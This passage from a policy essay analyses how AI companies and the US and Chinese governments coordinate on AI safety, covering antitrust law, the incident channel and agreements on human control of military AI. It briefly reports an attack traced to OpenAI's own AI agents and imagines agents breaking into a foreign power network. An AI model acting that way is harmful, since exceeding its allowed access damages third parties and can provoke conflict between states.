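| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

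The accord is a mixed case because it combines an informal forum, chaired by a government, with verification by auditors. If the companies become more careful in 2027, that may be due less to the meetings than to the auditors or the risk that the government will legislate if the meetings fail.

The milestones also don't require companies to show their auditors' findings to each other. Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, so Company A could learn that Company B had been audited without learning what the auditor found. A would still learn something, since it would notice if B refused to hire an auditor, but a company that picks and pays its auditor may choose a lenient one. The American Conservative raises a similar doubt about the evaluators that Amodei favors. It says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it,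 and that METR's funding has indirect personal links to Anthropic's leaders.

The accord is also limited in subject. Its auditors monitor whether models behave safely, which concerns the danger all the companies share, and the published dates do not show when any company will train or release its next model. The accord's main advantage over the Frontier Model Forum is that it includes Musk's company.

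### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violators can face criminal charges and may have to pay private plaintiffs three times the damage they caused. Companies can break the law by exchanging information even if they don't agree on a price. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against 18 makers of cardboard boxes that had told one another their recent prices on request. Together they supplied about 90 percent of the boxes from plants in the southeastern United States.

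A good purpose is not a reliable defense under antitrust law. In the 1970s, a society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and declined to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had decided in favor of competition. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety would face the same objection, although they could argue that a joint safety measure is different from a ban on price competition.

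Companies have more legal freedom to share technical facts about a common danger, or to jointly ask the government to regulate them. This may be one reason the July letter and Amodei's essays were addressed largely to Washington. The table roughly ranks what AI developers might tell one another.

| Information | Error it could correct | Covered by the 2025 agreement | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
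| Jailbreaks and attacks | Shared danger | Yes | Low |
| Dangerous abilities of unreleased models | Shared danger and capability | Yes | Moderate |
| Training plans and release dates | Capability and intentions | No | High |
| A joint promise to delay | Intentions | No | Highest |

An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from cooperating on safety even where doing so might be legal. It calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise competition concerns.

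The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. AI developers lost an official explanation of how the agencies weigh a collaboration's benefits against its harm. The agencies had also said in the guidelines that they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had 20 percent of the market or less, but the leading AI developers would have been well above that limit. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

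Under a health care policy that the antitrust agencies dropped in 2023, hospitals could safely compare prices and wages if a third party collected the figures, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five hospitals contributed to each statistic, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. AI developers could describe past accidents under similar rules, but the rules would not work for release dates. A rival's release date helps to prevent a hasty decision only if it is known before the release, and an average of several companies' dates would not help.

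Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under competition and export law. Supporters of pacing have also sought a waiver, which would go further than guidance. Even if the agencies promised not to prosecute, companies would still be open to private claims, such as the class action filed in September 2026, unless Congress changed the law.

The case against an exemption is serious. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel of established companies and burden start-ups and developers of openly released models with costs they could not bear. Talking helped both the students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment and the sugar refiners to raise prices, which gives this argument some support. Suppose Company A tells Company B that its next model won't be ready before June. B might use the time to finish its safety tests,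 or it might put off a price cut it would otherwise have needed to keep its customers. The message is the same in both cases, so a regulator reading the minutes could not tell which would follow.

Karpf objects to the companies setting the pace at all. If a regulator set it, the companies would need to exchange fewer plans and might not need an exemption. An exemption limited to safety tests, with an independent body receiving the dates, would also be less risky than letting competitors discuss their schedules directly.

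### Evidence about beliefs

The first step of the chain is carrying information. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members have exchanged jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. Recipients could test much of what they received themselves, so they probably believed it, although no company has published an account of such tests.

There is no public evidence of the third step, more accurate beliefs. No published memo, forecast or testimony shows that an AI company revised its estimate of a rival's capability, plans or resolve because of something it heard at a forum or because of the pacing statements. Altman's reply shows that he agreed with Amodei, but not that he had previously misjudged what Anthropic wanted.

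Some companies changed their conduct, but not clearly because of talk. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, and he described it as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard, not as a response to a rival's promise. The change most plausibly due to talk is Altman's promise to admit evaluators, which he made on the same day that Amodei made his. But public pressure after the Hugging Face attack may have influenced Altman more than any new belief about Anthropic.

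Any effect of a forum would also have to be distinguished from the effects of what rivals learn in other ways. According to Meserole's testimony, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score 87 percent on a well-known programming test a year later. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and one that Anthropic announced in April scored 93 percent. Outsiders could thus make a fair guess at the general rate of progress from published results, without attending any meeting, but could not tell from them which company would reach a given level first.

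People who change jobs also carry information between rivals without a forum, though this too is cheap talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that candidates sometimes name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of what matters to recruits.

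Lawsuits might eventually produce better evidence. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. If the companies have to hand over internal documents, these may include estimates of rivals' release dates from before and after the companies' meetings. Researchers could compare those estimates with the actual release dates.

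## Government dialogues on AI

The Frontier Model Forum includes no Chinese companies, but the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. These arrangements let neither government inspect the other's AI projects, so the dialogue is an informal forum.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. No second round followed while Joe Biden was president.

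That November, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this. This was probably easy to promise, since neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and neither could check the other. But American officials had been asking China for such a statement for months, so they at least learned that China was willing to make one.

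President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The following week, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

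At the Washington summit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and open the incident channel, but their governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

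The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred wording, since both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. But "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so the American name, read literally, would exclude the ordinary AI agents that have caused the incidents so far.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

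Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention these topics.

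### Did the November round take place?

The governments had promised another round in November. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and told a reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, later gave the date as 27 November without naming a source. News coverage from late November doesn't appear to mention a meeting on that day, so it is unclear whether the round took place.

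Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, but a conversation between two presidents cannot replace talks in which specialists compare how they test models.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Even less is known about the incident channel. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it, although the governments might keep a successful warning secret.

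An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. Each would require different people on both sides. Engineers could discuss how a model was stolen, but a market crash would concern central banks.

The governments also have to connect the channel to their existing military contacts. Bessent and He lead trade talks, while the two defense ministries have their own working group on crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that this group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers would probably be the first to decide whether it was an attack, so a warning to the trade ministry might reach them too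 late.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

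The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The table compares this with the two earlier agreements.

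| Agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | In writing: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | In writing: the same |
| September 2026 | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel for "super intelligence" | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel for AI |
| November 2026 | On television: a human must be involved in major military operations | In writing: AI should stay under human control |

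The Shenzhen understanding is a weak signal because it has no shared text. If China later let an AI system launch an attack by itself, it could say it had never promised not to. The promise is also not very credible by Lindsay's standard, because neither government has staked much on it.

Even Bessent's wording leaves room for disagreement. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone choosing to destroy one truck would be making a military decision but not taking a major military action. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It also reports that when Trump was asked what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, he replied that he and Xi had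 not discussed definitions.

The leaders may have said more to each other in private, but commanders can't follow a rule they haven't been given. A written rule would also be hard to verify, because an outside observer of a missile strike can't see whether an officer studied the target for ten minutes or approved it in a second. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Humans would then control few decisions, even though they were involved in all of them.

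### What each side might have wrong

The two governments could misjudge who is ahead in AI. Bessent said in the same interview that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump felt able to approve the talks because he was confident of the American lead. So observers in each country could take the talks as evidence that their own side was ahead.

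Talking would probably not settle this. China could exaggerate its progress to suggest that American chip restrictions are useless, or play it down to suggest that they are unnecessary. Each country's computing power would be better evidence, but some of China's is hidden. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centers it rents abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing is unlikely to tell American officials how many chips its companies have smuggled.

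Each side could also be wrong about whether the other intends to race. Promises of restraint would reveal little, so each would judge the other by its actions. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two leaders. American officials could explain which chips the rules cover, and Chinese companies could check this when they tried to buy some. But the officials couldn't easily prove that they would relax the rules if China slowed down.

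China may be judging American intentions correctly. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. To find out whether his position would change if China held back, Chinese officials would need to see American companies' plans for training new models and the government's plans for regulating them. Some of those plans are secret, and others may not exist yet.

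Each government might overestimate how many military decisions the other has handed to machines, and automate its own forces to keep up. Liao says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent. The evidence that would correct an overestimate is in command procedures and software, which both countries guard closely. Liao also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials from the two governments could write some together without revealing their procedures or software.

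Dialogue could help most when one side misreads the cause of an AI incident. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if AI agents got into its sensitive systems.

Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network. If Washington calls only after China has found them, its claim that the break-in was an accident carries little weight, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Washington is more credible if it calls first and explains which machines the agents have reached and how to shut them out, because a real attacker would be giving up its access. The power company could also confirm these details in its own records. China could then stop the break-in before deciding how to respond, although the details would not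 prove that it was an accident.

However, Washington can give such a warning only if it knows about the break-in before China does. If the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been Chinese, then during the four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, American officials might have sincerely denied any American involvement and later had to retract the denial. The incident channel therefore depends on how quickly companies find their own mistakes and report them to their governments.

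### A cheap safeguard or a way to gain time

Supporters of the dialogue argue that a misread incident could do enormous harm and that a channel for explaining it requires few resources. LaRoche calls the hotline "a step in the right direction" but warns that the countries lack shared criteria for using it. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that cooperation could start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

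Critics can point out that governments suspended earlier military talks and left hotline calls unanswered when relations were worst. The AI dialogue may be especially fragile because it is part of the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end it. It survived the first such quarrel, at least formally. On 24 November, a week after Washington tightened its chip rules, China extended its suspension of export controls on several minerals instead of retaliating.

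A second criticism is that one side could use the talks to gain time. Chinese commentators predicted before the September summit that Washington would keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI, and two months later it did. Americans could suspect China of offering cooperation on safety to get better chips, since it had already complained in Geneva about restrictions. But a country gains time only if its rival slows down while they talk, and there is no sign that either has.

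Gilad Abiri raises a more practical objection in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He welcomes the incident channel but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Institutes that compare tests

In 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of public institutes that test AI models or study their risks. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, for its general knowledge, its ability in different languages and its tendency to make things up. Later exercises covered AI agents.

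Comparing methods is useful because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they word the questions or grade the answers differently. Members also don't have to trust one another's results, since they can repeat the test. But the network cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model, and most of its members are friendly countries that would have little reason to fear each other even without it.

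The same methods can provide information about a rival without its help. In 2025 the American institute tested downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. China can't examine the strongest American models as closely, because their developers don't offer them for download. If the two governments exchanged testing methods, as Bessent proposed, China would still have to rely on American companies to report the results for those models.

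### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a declaration on AI security at an online meeting organized by French President Emmanuel Macron. According to Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, the developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of human control, and a public directory is to list the non-sensitive results.

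The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions, so a company that broke its promises would risk little more than embarrassment. The directory could still be informative, because rivals would notice if a company published nothing about a new model. But the company could reply that its results were too sensitive to publish, and the results that worried its rivals most probably would be sensitive.

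British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be a priority when his country chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He may meet resistance, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Scientists who meet unofficially

Chinese and Western scientists have also met without representing their governments. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023 and has included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants recommended that countries agree in advance on how to report AI incidents and respond to emergencies.

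Two years later, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel. The scientists may have influenced the two governments, but there is no evidence as direct as Khrushchev's letter about the "black boxes" that scientists had proposed at Pugwash. Trump's advisers could also have got the idea from the nuclear hotline or from that summer's break-ins. Chinese participants usually need their government to at least tolerate their involvement, so it can be unclear, as it was at Pugwash, whose opinion they are giving.

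Another unofficial dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has produced a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. This is modest work, but the two governments have not yet defined an "incident". They could adopt a definition from such a group without trusting its members, because officials on both sides could test it on past break-ins to see which ones they would have had to report.
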